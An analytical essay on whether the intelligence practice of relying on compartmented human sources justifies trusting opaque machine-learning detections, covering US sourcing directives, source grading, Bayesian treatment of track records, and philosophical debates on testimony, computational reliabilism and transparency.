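# Compartmented human sources as a precedent for trusting unexplained machine detections

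## What analysts are told about a compartmented source, and the argument drawn from it

Human intelligence is information that a government obtains from people, most of whom pass it on in secret. Case officers recruit, meet and question these people. Analysts compare the resulting reports with satellite images, intercepted messages and the foreign press, and write assessments for ministers and commanders. They seldom learn who the source was. A *compartmented source* is a person who supplies secret information and whose identity and exact access an intelligence service withholds from the analysts. *Access* means the position or contacts that let the source know the thing reported. Instead of a name, analysts get a *source descriptor*, a short text about the source's access, past reliability and possible bias.

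Analysts now also receive the output of machine-learning models that mark a vehicle, a building or a pattern of activity. Some of these models have tested well but produce no reasons that a person could check. The old practice of relying on unnamed human sources looks like a precedent for trusting such models. If an analyst may trust a stranger because colleagues have vetted him and he has been right before, it seems odd to refuse the same trust to a model that testers have vetted and that has been right before. Whether the precedent holds depends on what relying on a human source involves.

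### From the source to the analyst

In an invented case, a clerk in the transport directorate of a foreign defence ministry hears from a colleague that eleven crates of missile parts have gone to a depot in the north. He tells his case officer at a meeting in a third country.

The case officer hears the whole story and can *debrief* the clerk, or question him about what he saw, how he learned the rest and from whom. The officer can ask whether he saw the shipping papers and why the colleague would tell him. Afterwards the officer writes two accounts. The first describes the operation, including where they met, what the clerk was paid and whether he seemed frightened. It stays in a restricted channel and uses a cover name for the clerk. The second gives the information about the crates, and the officer adds a judgment to it. *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, by the former national security officers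 O'Neil, Lawler and Mears, says this judgment covers how reliable the source is, which parts of the information other evidence supports, what the officer has assumed and what needs following up.

A reports officer then edits the text for distribution, removing the cover name, the meeting and any other detail that would let a reader trace the report to the clerk. The colleague becomes "a contact", and the eleven crates may become "about ten" if only a handful of people ever saw the exact count. The officer adds a serial number, the date the information was current, a classification, a list of permitted readers, perhaps a comment on how the report fits earlier ones, and the descriptor.

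The analyst may receive only a single page. She knows things that neither officer knows, such as what last week's satellite images of the depot show, and her job is to compare the report with that information. She cannot telephone the clerk, but she can send a question back down the chain and wait. She also cannot always tell whether two reports with similar descriptors come from two people or the same person, so she may wrongly treat the second as confirmation of the first.

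The analyst's readers learn even less about the source. Some reports carry a tearline, a mark below which officers write a version for people with lower clearances. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, allows officers to leave "source identifying and associated operational information" out of that version. The agencies remove all sourcing from anything meant for the public.

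### Why services withhold the name

The most obvious reason to withhold the clerk's name is that he may die if it gets out. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet counterintelligence, began selling names to the KGB in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of the people he betrayed. A service cannot know in advance which employees will betray its sources, so it limits how many people know each name. Secrecy also helps keep a source alive and willing to report, and people who might volunteer in future watch what happens to those who did. When a foreign partner service runs the source, it often sets the terms, and the receiving service may not know the name either.

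A source descriptor can only be so specific, because the more exactly it describes someone's access, the fewer people it fits. "An official with access to defence transport records" might fit hundreds of people, while "a member of the committee that approved the shipment" might fit five, and a hostile service that obtained the report could question all five. An early version of ODNI's *ICD 208*, a directive on writing for a wider readership, reflects this tension by requiring authors to protect sources and methods while still giving "insight, to the extent possible, into the quality and reliability of underlying sources".

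### The American rules on sourcing

Two directives govern what American analysts pass on about their sources. Both stem from a law that Congress passed in 2004 after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, as McMahon recounts in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024).

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), sets nine tradecraft standards. The first is that an analytic product "properly describes quality and credibility of underlying sources, data, and methodologies", and analysts are to use source descriptors to do this. Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, defines a descriptor as a brief narrative of "factors that affect or indicate the quality or credibility of a single source". Both directives list the same factors, which are "accuracy and completeness, possible denial and deception,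 age and continued currency of information", "technical elements of collection", and "source access, validation, motivation, possible bias, or expertise".

The factors a source descriptor can cover include validation, motive, access, bias and expertise, but none of them is compulsory. The wording is "can include" in Directive 203 and "may include" in Directive 206, so a descriptor that omits the source's motive breaks no rule. Analysts therefore get at most a phrase or two about *asset validation*, the continuing check that a source is who he claims to be, has the access he claims, and is not lying or working for the other side.

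Directive 206 also specifies who writes the descriptor. Analysts may write their own for publicly available material that no government open-source unit has already reported on. For intelligence reports, they must take the descriptor from the report itself, and they must flag and explain any substantial change. The analyst's opinion of the clerk therefore comes from the people who handled him. Her endnote identifies the agency that published the report, or the country of the partner service, but never the person. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, in which she describes the strengths and weaknesses of all her sources together and notes where they support or contradict one another.

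Both directives specify what analysts should disclose about their sources, but neither sets a threshold for how good a source must be before anyone relies on it. The closest guidance is the second tradecraft standard in ODNI's Directive 203, which lets analysts base their confidence on the quantity and quality of the source material, among other things. Analysts express likelihood in separate terms, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent), and may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

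### Grades and descriptors

NATO forces and many police services express the same judgment as a letter and a number. The system is also called the Admiralty code because it came from British naval intelligence in the Second World War.

| Grade | Reliability of the source | Grade | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
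| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter rates the source on his history and standing. The number rates the report, mainly on whether it makes sense and agrees with what other sources have supplied. The two are meant to vary independently, since a liar can pass on a fact that three other people confirm (E1) and an excellent source can repeat an absurd rumour (A5). F and 6 mean that there is too little information to judge, and are not criticisms. For example, a volunteer who walked into an embassy yesterday is rated F.

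Signals intelligence has also used source descriptors. In 2005 GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, began attaching them to its reports on Iran, when no other signals agency did so. The format had fields for access, identity and reliability. *Coming Soon to GCHQ Reports Source Descriptors* (2005), an article in SIDToday, a leaked internal newsletter of the American signals agency, gives a sample entry with the values "Direct", "Admiral A to Captain B" and "Uncertain". A report based on an intercept can identify people more easily than one from a recruited spy, because the admiral did not know that anyone was listening and will not be executed for it.

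For the clerk, a descriptor in prose might read like this. It is invented, but the ingredients are the ones in the directives.

> The source is a mid-level defence ministry official with indirect access to this information, which he got from a colleague who handled the shipment. He has reported reliably since 2022, and other sources have corroborated some of his reporting. He is paid, and he may overstate the importance of his contacts.

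An officer who graded it might settle on C3. The text covers access, record, motive and bias in three sentences, but it is vague where a statistician would want exact figures. It doesn't give the number of reports the clerk has filed since 2022, or how many of them anyone could check. "Reliably" could mean eight right out of ten or 49 out of 50, and "some" could mean one.

The words "which he obtained from a colleague who handled the shipment" give a small explanation of how a clerk at a desk in the capital knew about crates in the north. If the analyst knows from elsewhere that military police, not the transport directorate, move missile parts, she has a reason to doubt the report even though she knows nothing else about the clerk.

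### Machine detections and opaque models

A *machine detection* is a model's output indicating that a particular object, person, pattern or event is present in the data. Suppose an intelligence service trains a neural network to find missile storage sites in satellite radar images. Engineers show it thousands of image tiles that people have labelled "storage site" or "something else", and after each batch a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights to bring the output closer to the labels. The trained network computes a long series of weighted sums from the pixel values of a new tile and produces a single score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold the engineers chose, the analyst's screen shows a box around a building and the score, say 0.94.

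Often the analyst can look inside the box, see the revetments and loading cranes, and judge for herself. In that case the model has only marked where to look, and nobody needs to trust it much. The hard case is when she sees a warehouse like any other. Radar images are difficult for people to read, and the network may be responding to a faint regularity in the roofs or the spacing of the roads, or to a quirk of the images it was trained on. Anyone with the right permissions can inspect every weight and repeat every calculation, but a list of several million multiplications does not explain the detection. An *opaque model* is one whose route from input to output nobody can state in terms that a person can check.

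Directive 203 asks for a description of "methodologies" as well as sources, and McMahon reads the word as broad enough to cover a note on the part that an AI tool played. So a detection could carry a descriptor too. An invented one:

> An automated classifier, which gives no reasons for its detections, marked this building as a missile storage site. In tests, it marked 92 of 100 known storage sites and 30 of 1,000 ordinary warehouses in the same region. Nobody has tested it on images taken in snow.

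This descriptor is better in one respect than what the analyst gets about the clerk, because it gives numbers, including the number of false alarms, and states a condition under which they may not hold. But it has no equivalent of the colleague who handled the shipment. The model has access to the site only in the sense that the building appears in the radar image. The descriptor doesn't say which feature of the building led to the score, or whether that feature has anything to do with missiles, because that information isn't available.

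### The argument

The following argument for treating the two alike is a reconstruction. Neither O'Neil and his co-authors nor McMahon states it, although parts of it are close to what they and others have written.

1. An analyst may act on a report from a source she cannot examine, provided that competent people have vetted the source and its earlier reports have mostly proved right.
2. Competent people can vet an opaque model, and its earlier detections can mostly prove right.
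3. Vetting and record are what justify relying on the unseen human source. Nothing else that a person has and an opaque model lacks is needed.
4. Therefore an analyst may act on a detection by an opaque model that has good vetting and a good record.

A short version of the argument would leave out line 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Someone could accept that analysts rightly trust the clerk and that the classifier has passed its tests, and still hold that trust in the clerk rests partly on something the classifier cannot supply.

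The phrase "act on" is also ambiguous. Acting on a report may mean weighing it with other evidence, pointing another satellite at the depot, or bombing the depot. The American rules support a modest reading. Directive 203 tells analysts to use all available relevant information and to consider alternative explanations, and nothing in it suggests that one report from one unnamed person should be enough for a grave decision. Analysts ordinarily treat a compartmented report as one input of several, so their practice is not enough to justify a strike based on a detection alone.

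The practice is also less blind than line 1 makes it sound. Some people know who the clerk is. A case officer has asked him in person how he knew what he reported, and if the analyst has a doubt, she can send it to someone. With the opaque model, nobody has the missing explanation, not even the engineers, so no clearance would get it for the analyst.

A defender of the argument can reasonably answer that the analyst gets a claim and a rating in both cases, and cannot use an explanation that is withheld from her. She relies on the competence of whoever did the checking, and testers who ran a classifier on 1,100 buildings may have checked it more thoroughly than any case officer ever checked a clerk. The objector can reply that the case officer's questions are part of the checking, and that they catch errors a count of past successes would miss. For instance, a source whose old access has lapsed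 keeps his excellent record until his first wrong report. Much of the dispute is about whether asking why a source or classifier is right adds anything to counting how often it has been right, which is partly a matter of theory and partly one for experiment.

The two also differ in motive, and the difference does not simply favour the clerk. He wants money and may exaggerate. He may be a *fabricator*, who invents his reports, or a *controlled source*, whom his own government secretly directs. A classifier has no motive to deceive the analyst, but the people who hide missiles want to mislead it, and anyone with access to its training images might want to as well.

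### Who argues near it

The published position that sounds most like the argument comes from O'Neil and colleagues, who write that organisations should manage generative AI "like a human source". They apply the comparison to every stage of handling a source. Before adopting a model, its users should find out its record on the specific task and how it behaves when it does not know something. They should log what they asked, what it answered and whether the answer later held up. They should stop using a model for questions on which it is known to fail, and when the provider updates it, they should "treat it as a new source and revalidate", since its earlier reliability may not carry over.

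This is advice on handling sources, and it does not license trust. If anything, the authors are warning against it. Two of them ran sources whose reports checked out for months and then proved wrong in key places, because the sources had learned what their handlers wanted to hear and filled the gaps by inference. They give no names or numbers, but they use the anecdote to argue that a good record is not enough. Their comparison also puts the user in the case officer's position. They recommend asking the model what it is assuming and what would change its conclusion, which a person can do with a chatbot but not with a classifier that returns a box and a score. The analyst in the argument is further along the chain and can question neither the clerk nor the classifier.

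A counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin takes a view more favourable to line 1 in *AI and Expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Martin describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to a service. A policymaker cannot attend another government's deliberations or stand beside an enemy's missiles, so the service recruits sources and takes satellite photographs. On this description, everyone who uses intelligence normally relies on others' observations and judgements, and nobody should find it scandalous to rely on machines in the same way. But the delegate Martin describes is an organisation of people who collect and interpret, and his definition does not settle whether that organisation may in turn rely on something none of its members can explain.

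McMahon, a senior American analyst who wrote his paper on a fellowship at Harvard, takes the opposite view. He writes that analysts who use an AI tool will need "to understand and explain how results were achieved". For generative tools, he says, this means the tool must cite documents that the analyst can open, quote them faithfully, and separate fact from description. If a surveillance team saw a suspect run red lights and drive the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should list those facts before describing the driving as evasive. An opaque classifier that marks a warehouse fails this standard because it gives a conclusion without the facts behind it.

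McMahon's reason is partly a prediction that, without such understanding, trust in the tools and use of them are unlikely to succeed. Even if that is true of today's analysts, those who did rely on a well-tested classifier might not be making a mistake. He also worries about error, and mentions facial recognition that has led to mistaken arrests. The amendment he proposes to Directive 203 is narrower than his principle. It would require analysts who use generative AI to explain the reasoning and evidence behind their own judgments, but he notes that it would not cover the mass of data that machine learning may have processed before it reached them. The detection of a storage site is data of this kind, so an analyst could satisfy the amendment by explaining why a missile site in the north matters, without knowing why the classifier detected one.

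Others inside the CIA share his unease. *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis*, an article the agency published, objects that users are expected to trust chatbots without being able to verify how they weigh information, or even which information they use. An analyst could say almost the same of the clerk and his colleague, and a defender of the argument would press that comparison. In GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, the agency's chief AI officer, Raman, calls for attention to explainability because of AI's "black box" nature, and for a human who can make a judgment at the end. A defender of the argument would agree that a human should make that judgment but deny that the human needs the explanation.

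Official policy has so far addressed responsibility more than trust. Under Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), intelligence staff remain accountable for conclusions they draw with the help of AI, and they must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate. Where relevant, agencies must also design and deploy AI so that staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* still lists how much confidence a machine-generated finding deserves as an open question. Meanwhile, fewer people are adding their judgment to some reports. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director promised "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years.

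Directive 505 requires agencies to tell the recipients of data when AI produced or substantially influenced it, for instance by a watermark, unless operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent this. Its drafters may not have intended this result, but an analyst could therefore receive a machine detection without knowing that it came from a machine, for the same reasons that she isn't told the clerk's name.

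## Theory: what a track record justifies without an explanation

The argument for treating an opaque model the same way as the clerk depends on its third line, that vetting and a good record are all that justify relying on an unseen source. Part of that claim can be worked out with probability theory, which shows how much a record of past successes should change the analyst's confidence in the next report.

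### What one report does to the odds

Suppose a detector searches radar images for missile launch sites. In tests on known locations, it flagged 90 per cent of the launch sites and 2 per cent of the locations without one. The *likelihood ratio* of a report is how many times more probable the report is if it is true than if it is false. For a detection by this detector, the ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.02, or 45. Legal scholars commonly use the same ratio to measure the relevance of evidence at trial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*.

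To find the probability that there is a launch site, the analyst needs a *prior*, her estimate before the report arrived, as well as the ratio. If one in every 100 candidate places in the region is a launch site, her prior odds are 1 to 99. She multiplies them by the ratio of 45 to get 45 to 99, a probability of 45 in 144, or about 31 per cent. This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Counting gives the same answer. Among 10,000 candidate places there are 100 launch sites, and the detector fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 198 of the 9,900 empty places, so only 90 of its 288 detections are real.

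Even this good detector's detections are wrong more than two times in three, because empty places are so common. In *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of how intelligence services assess human reporting, Tucker thinks the services often overlook this kind of prior probability. He treats the reliability of a source as a likelihood and the credibility of the information as a prior, and he criticizes the Admiralty code for listing the two without combining them. He blames some intelligence failures on people who believed a trusted source's claim without accounting for how implausible it was.

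The figures of 90 and 2 per cent apply to a detector that is working as it did in the tests. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that something has gone wrong and the detector would report a launch site whatever was on the ground. The probability of a report is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.905 for a real site, which is almost unchanged, and 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069 for an empty place, which is more than three times the old figure. The likelihood ratio falls to about 13, and the 1 per cent prior rises only to about 12 per cent.

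The calculation is the same whether the reporter is a machine or a person. Suppose a clerk has the same record as the detector, and there is a 5 per cent chance that his own government controls him and has told him to report a launch site at a dummy base. The analyst again arrives at 12 per cent. For the detector, the 5 per cent might be the chance that it is working outside its tested conditions, for example on images taken in snow, where it marks every cleared field.

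| Case | Likelihood ratio | A 1% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector as tested | 45 | 31% |
| With a 5% chance that it reports a site regardless | 13 | 12% |
| The same 5%, but with false alarms cut from 2% to 0.2% | 17 | 15% |
| False alarms still at 2%, but with the 5% cut to 1% | 30 | 23% |

Making the detector ten times better at ignoring empty places would help little while the 5 per cent remained. Even a detector that never made an ordinary mistake could not exceed a ratio of 20 (1 divided by 0.05). Whether to trust the clerk or the model therefore depends heavily on how far anyone can check and reduce that 5 per cent.

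### Which failures a record can expose

A good record quickly reduces some risks. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the clerk invents his reports, and that invented reports turn out right half the time and honest ones nine times in ten. Colleagues check ten of his reports and all are right. An honest clerk would get that result about 35 per cent of the time, and a fabricator about once in a thousand times. The chance that he is a fabricator therefore drops from 5 per cent to less than 0.02 per cent.

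A controlled source defeats this method because the service behind him chooses what he reports. Tucker describes how an adversary sends a stream of true but unimportant facts through a source and then slips in one large and harmful lie. If such a source is always right before the lie, ten correct reports out of ten raise the chance that he is controlled from 5 to about 13 per cent, because honest sources make mistakes. A careful service would have him make a few mistakes too, and the record would then leave the chance at 5 per cent.

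One solution would be to judge the big report only against earlier reports of the same importance. Tucker finds that this class would be too small for any statistics and might contain only the report in question.

The model's failure in snow has the same structure, although nobody intends it. Testing the detector on a thousand summer images would give the same results whether or not it fails in snow, so the record is no evidence either way. But engineers can find images with snow and run the test this week, whereas no case officer can test what the clerk will report on the day his controllers decide to lie. However, engineers can only test conditions that they think of or happen to meet, and nobody knows how many others there are.

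Human sources also have short track records. A source who errs at random in 5 per cent of his reports still has about one chance in 13 of filing 50 in a row without an error. Tucker argues that probabilities about human sources usually have to be judgements, like the odds a person would think fair in a bet, because the sources file too few reports to measure frequencies. The launch-site detector's 90 and 2 per cent come from measured frequencies, but the 5 per cent used with them is as much a judgement for the detector as for the clerk.

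Such failures also persist from one report to the next. Suppose the detector fires on the same place again in an image taken a week later. If it made only ordinary, independent mistakes, the second detection would multiply the odds by 45 again. But snow that misled it the first time will probably mislead it the second time. With the 5 per cent included, the two detections together have a likelihood ratio of only about 16, against 13 for one. Two sources, each with its own unrelated 5 per cent, would have a combined ratio of about 172, which would raise the 1 per cent prior to about 63 per cent.

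Tucker gives a more extreme example of the value of independence. An analyst asks a source for a seven-digit number, and the source, who cannot remember it, guesses. That guess is worthless alone. If a second source who has had no contact with the first gives the same seven digits, the odds against coincidence are ten million to one. The number is then probably right, unless something else, such as a familiar taxi firm's telephone number, made both sources think of it. So it does harm to hide from the analyst whether two reports come from the same person. Agreement between two models trained on the same images also calls for caution, since they may make the same mistakes.

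### What makes a witness or a sensor credible

The 5 per cent lumps together everything that could have gone wrong. David Schum's *Knowledge, probability, and credibility* separates these possible failures by treating the credibility of a human source as a cascaded inference, a chain of uncertain steps between "the clerk says that crates went north" and "crates went north". Each step corresponds to an attribute of the source, and Bayes' theorem combines the steps. Schum and Martin's *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* gives formulas for combining such evidence in trials and tests how consistently people value it.

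Schum, Gheorghe Tecuci and others later divided the attributes into two groups in a textbook for intelligence analysts. *Competence* covers access and understanding, and *credibility* covers truthfulness, objectivity and powers of observation. A truthful source believes what he says, and an objective one based that belief on the evidence rather than on what he hoped or expected. The clerk could be truthful about the eleven crates and still be wrong because he wants his news to matter.

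Evidence from sensors raises different questions from human testimony, and the source's sincerity is not among them. Schum's *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* has one section on the credibility of tangible evidence, such as objects and images, and another on the competence and credibility of people who testify. The usual questions about a sensor reading are whether it is authentic, whether the device is accurate enough to tell one thing from another, and whether it would give the same reading again.

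A learned model doesn't fit neatly into either the questions for a sensor or those for a human witness. Like a sensor, it gives the same score for the same image every time, and engineers can measure its accuracy. But a radar measures reflected energy, and physicists know how the measurement depends on the target. The classifier also infers from the pattern of energy that the target is a launch site, and it learned to make that inference from examples. Most of the questions for a human witness therefore apply to it in an altered form.

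| Attribute | Question about the clerk | Question about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Could he, or his colleague, have seen the shipment? | Does the image contain anything that depends on missiles being there? |
| Understanding | Can he tell missile parts from pump parts? | Did training pick out launch sites, or something that happened to go with them? |
| Truthfulness | Does he believe what he reports? | None, though somebody may have tampered with the images |
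| Objectivity | Do money or hopes colour what he believes? | Did the people who labelled the training images lean one way? |
| Observation | How good were the light, his eyes and his memory? | How good were the resolution, the angle and the weather? |

Tucker would remove understanding from the list, because a source can pass on true information that he does not understand. In his example, a mole gives valuable secrets to a colleague, who carries them to the other side without understanding them. This helps the case for the model, because it can carry information about a missile without having the concept of one.

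A good track record can mislead when the channel carries information about something other than the target. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The paper also discusses a network whose developers claimed it could identify criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. They had built no theory or concept of criminality into it, and its accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and testing databases. Both systems would have had good descriptors. A person who learned that the wolf classifier relied on snow would know to distrust it on pictures of huskies in winter before its record deteriorated.

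### Whether a hearer needs evidence about the speaker

Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. David Hume thought that we believe testimony because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. On this view, called reductionism, a hearer needs evidence that the speaker is reliable, and trust in testimony reduces to ordinary inference from experience. Elizabeth Fricker has defended a version in which the hearer must watch the particular speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, replied that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another, and that children believe what they hear before they have any evidence. More recently, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge have defended default trust, the position that a hearer may accept what a speaker tells her unless she has a reason not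 to. Coady argues that nobody has personally checked enough reports to supply the evidence Hume demands.

The dispute matters less for the clerk than it first seems. Default trust gives way when there is a reason for doubt, and an analyst has several reasons to doubt a paid informant inside a hostile ministry. Both camps would therefore want evidence that he is reliable. Intelligence services want it too, which is why an officer grades yesterday's walk-in F and why asset validation exists. If trust in the clerk rests entirely on such evidence, the same kind of evidence can support trust in a model, and the third line of the argument looks stronger.

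Default trust matters more further along the chain. The analyst has no evidence of her own about the case officer, and she hasn't checked the reports officer's editing. She takes their word because they are colleagues doing a job that she has no particular reason to doubt, and she would take a tester's word about a classifier in the same way. If she is entitled to trust her colleagues, it is hard to see why she should not be entitled to trust the tester. The human chain is often longer, and reliability falls at each link. Tucker multiplies the reliabilities, so a source who receives information with a reliability of 0.5 and passes it on with a reliability of 0.9 delivers it with a reliability of 0.45. The information about the crates went through a colleague, a clerk, a case officer and a reports officer before it reached the analyst.

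Some defences of default trust do not cover machines. Burge argues that an intelligible statement normally comes from a rational being, and that rational beings aim at the truth. A score of 0.94 beside a warehouse comes from a procedure that minimised errors on a set of labelled images. Anyone who trusts that score by default is trusting the people who chose the images, and should want to know who they were.

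### Computational reliabilism and the replies to it

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity for computer simulations, and others now apply his definition to machine learning. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. A large neural network is essentially opaque to every human, since nobody could follow each of its multiplications.

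Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask how anyone can be justified in believing the results of such a process. They start from process reliabilism, the theory the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next will probably be good too, but a good cup from a bad machine is luck and gives no reason to expect another.

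According to computational reliabilism, a person who believes a claim because of a reliable computer simulation is justified in believing it, even if she cannot inspect the steps behind it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this account to machine learning.

Durán and Formanek add a demand that Goldman does not make. A researcher who calls a simulation reliable has to be able to give reasons for doing so, and they name four kinds:

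- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the real world;
- robustness analysis, which means seeing whether differently built models agree;
- the history of the method's successes and failures;
- the knowledge of experts.

Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge on its own as a weak reason for trust, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They regard verification and validation as stronger reasons, though they cannot measure how much each contributes. All of these reasons need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain of support ends.

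This is close to what a service already does with the clerk. Its officers compare his reports with other evidence, look for agreement among independent sources, keep a history and ask an experienced officer for an opinion. Computational reliabilism explains well why line 1 of the argument is true. It also supports line 3 directly, because it makes reliability sufficient without insight.

Humphreys himself raised one of the main difficulties, arguing that a single grave error can destroy our grounds for calling a system reliable even if it hardly changes the success rate. Durán gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed after launch. About 37 seconds into the flight, the guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal speed into a 16-bit one, but the value was too large to fit. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 without checking it properly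 against the new rocket's flight path. The software had worked on every Ariane 4 flight and in all the testing on Ariane 5.

Durán replies that such errors happen when one of the indicators used to judge the system reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that people can trace which. A face recogniser stopped working well in the pandemic because one of its indicators held only for uncovered faces. Another system flagged a woman as a drug abuser because nobody had considered that her pets' prescriptions were under her name. He proposes that users state the conditions under which an indicator holds and rerun the system after a grave error. If the error recurs in an independent run under similar conditions, it is almost certainly systematic. If it does not, it may have been bad luck, and users can keep their opinion of the system.

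This defends the theory better than it protects the analyst. In each of Durán's cases, people identified the faulty indicator only after the harm. A trained classifier also gives the same answer every time it runs on the same image, so the analyst would need a new image for the second run, and there may not be time to get one. Durán's proposal to state the conditions is useful, and the invented descriptor did this when it mentioned snow, but whoever wrote it had to think of snow first.

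*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) also raises the problem of not knowing where errors come from, along with two others: how warrant passes from the checks to the result, and whether anyone can assess a device's reliability without considering its internal features. An engineer who doesn't know why a network works has little idea which conditions might make it fail, and that affects how she should test it.

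Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of the theory but amend it. They argue that reliability is a property of the whole process that produces a belief, including the person who forms it. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits is more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the novice. An analyst who reads a detector's score of 0.94 as a 94 per cent chance of a launch site makes the novice's mistake, and testing the detector alone would not reveal it.

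They also argue that the required success rate rises with the moral stakes. They borrow a stock example in which a man drives past his bank on a Friday, sees long queues and decides to come back the next day, because he remembers the bank being open on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, he arguably knows that the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be a disaster, he ought to check. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect knowledge, but the practical lesson holds regardless. A 12 per cent chance that a place contains a launch site may be ample reason to point another satellite at it, but is nowhere near enough to justify bombing it.

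Schmidt and Blatt say that most users need somebody else to vouch for the system. They want independent certifiers to do this, using a "construction model" in which developers list their main design choices, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. They doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use, and think some basic knowledge of the system's inner workings remains necessary.

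A different reply is that reliability may justify relying on a model but not trusting it, because trust also requires something like a belief that the other party means well or has given his word. Durán and a co-author review this debate under the name of the "extra factor". The clerk did give his word to the case officer, but a controlled source gives his just as readily. If giving their word makes honest people more careful, their record should already reflect that. An analyst estimating the chance that there is a launch site can therefore leave the extra factor out.

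### The double-standard debate

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think critics hold opaque models to a higher standard than people. They accept that developers cannot say in advance what rules a deep network will use on unfamiliar input, but people cannot reveal how they reach their decisions either. Human credit checkers rely heavily on intuition and first impressions to judge whether an applicant will repay a loan, and they favour a well-dressed applicant over an unshaven one. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, and the brain is largely a black box too.

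Zerilli and colleagues support some form of legal right to explanations, but they object to the demand to see an algorithm's inner workings. When officials explain a decision, they cite a few considerations that influenced them, in everyday terms of belief and desire, and this is generally enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, and Zerilli and colleagues want algorithmic decisions explained the same way.

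Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. Part of their case is that when a technical detail makes an artefact malfunction, people can understand the fault only through an explanation of its design. If the launch-site detector marks a fairground, engineers need to know what in the image or the network produced the score, because the same cause may have produced fifty other detections. Telling them that the detector "believed" the fairground was a launch site would not help. They also mention that people have a right to privacy, which protects them from intrusive questions, and that machines have none. The clerk also needs secrecy because exposure could kill him. Neither reason applies to a classifier, so a service that keeps the classifier's workings from its own analysts needs a different one.

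Zerilli and colleagues mostly use decisions as examples, such as whether to grant bail or reinstate an employee. They acknowledge that human reasons for such decisions belong to practical reason, which justifies actions, not theoretical reason, which justifies beliefs. A detection is a claim about what is on the ground. The analyst wants to know how the clerk came to know about the crates, not how he would justify a choice.

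The clerk's answer can be useful even if people are poor judges of their own minds. "A colleague who handled the shipment told me" is a statement about events outside his head, so the service can check whether the colleague exists, whether he was on duty that week and whether his unit handles missile parts. The clerk may be wrong about why he believed his colleague, or why he agreed to spy, but that doesn't make his account any harder to check. The double-standard argument therefore works against a demand that models reveal their inner processes when people cannot, but not against a demand for an account of where the information came from.

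An explanation of a model's score would name the image features that produced it. Some techniques are meant to identify those features, but experiments are needed to determine whether to believe their results. The same is true of what people say about themselves.

### Secrecy from the analyst and opacity to everyone

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and states may keep an algorithm secret on purpose. People may lack the technical skill to read it. The scale and workings of machine learning may also put it beyond anyone's understanding, however skilled and well informed they are.

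The clerk is opaque because a state keeps him secret. His report is opaque to the analyst by Humphreys's definition, because she does not know everything that bears on whether to believe it. But it isn't essentially opaque to her, since she could read the file if the director of the service cleared her for the restricted channel. If an analyst cannot make sense of error rates, her problem is the lack of skill that Burrell describes, and a statistician can help her. But neither clearance nor training would tell her why the network marked that particular warehouse.

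A case officer can answer for the clerk and has a chance to notice if the clerk's explanation is bad. An opaque detection may have nobody in that position, and this is the most serious structural objection to the precedent.

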